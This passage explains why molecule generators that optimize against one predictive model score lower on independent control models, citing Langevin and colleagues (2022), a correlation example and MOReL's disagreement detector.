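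Langevin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, repeated the experiment with three proteins and three generators, running each generator ten times. The optimized score rose during the search, but the control scores ended up lower than it on average and sometimes fell. The obvious explanation is that the generators had found features that only the model guiding the search associated with activity.

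Langevin and colleagues argue that the problem lay in the scoring models, not the generators. They compared the control scores with the range expected for molecules from the original data, and concluded that the gap existed before any optimization, because the models already scored ordinary molecules differently. In a separate test set, they also found that the top-scoring 5% of molecules were already biased in how closely they resembled each part of the training data.

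Suppose two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Molecules that score three standard deviations above the mean on one model will, on average, score only 1.5 above the mean on the other. The gap appears even if the molecules come from an existing catalogue.

A planner that relies on the first model's scores will still choose a molecule that performs worse than predicted, whether it designs the molecule or finds it in a catalogue. A novelty detector can't prevent this if the molecule is an ordinary one. Chemists call the range of molecules for which a model is reliable its applicability domain, and they often judge it by similarity to the training data. That check can reject strange molecules, but it will accept familiar ones that the model scores too highly.

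Disagreement between models is a more direct warning, and MOReL's detector uses it for state–action pairs. A designer could also stop the search when the control model's scores stop rising. But training the control model on its own data requires holding back a substantial part of the dataset, which leaves less for the model that guides the search.
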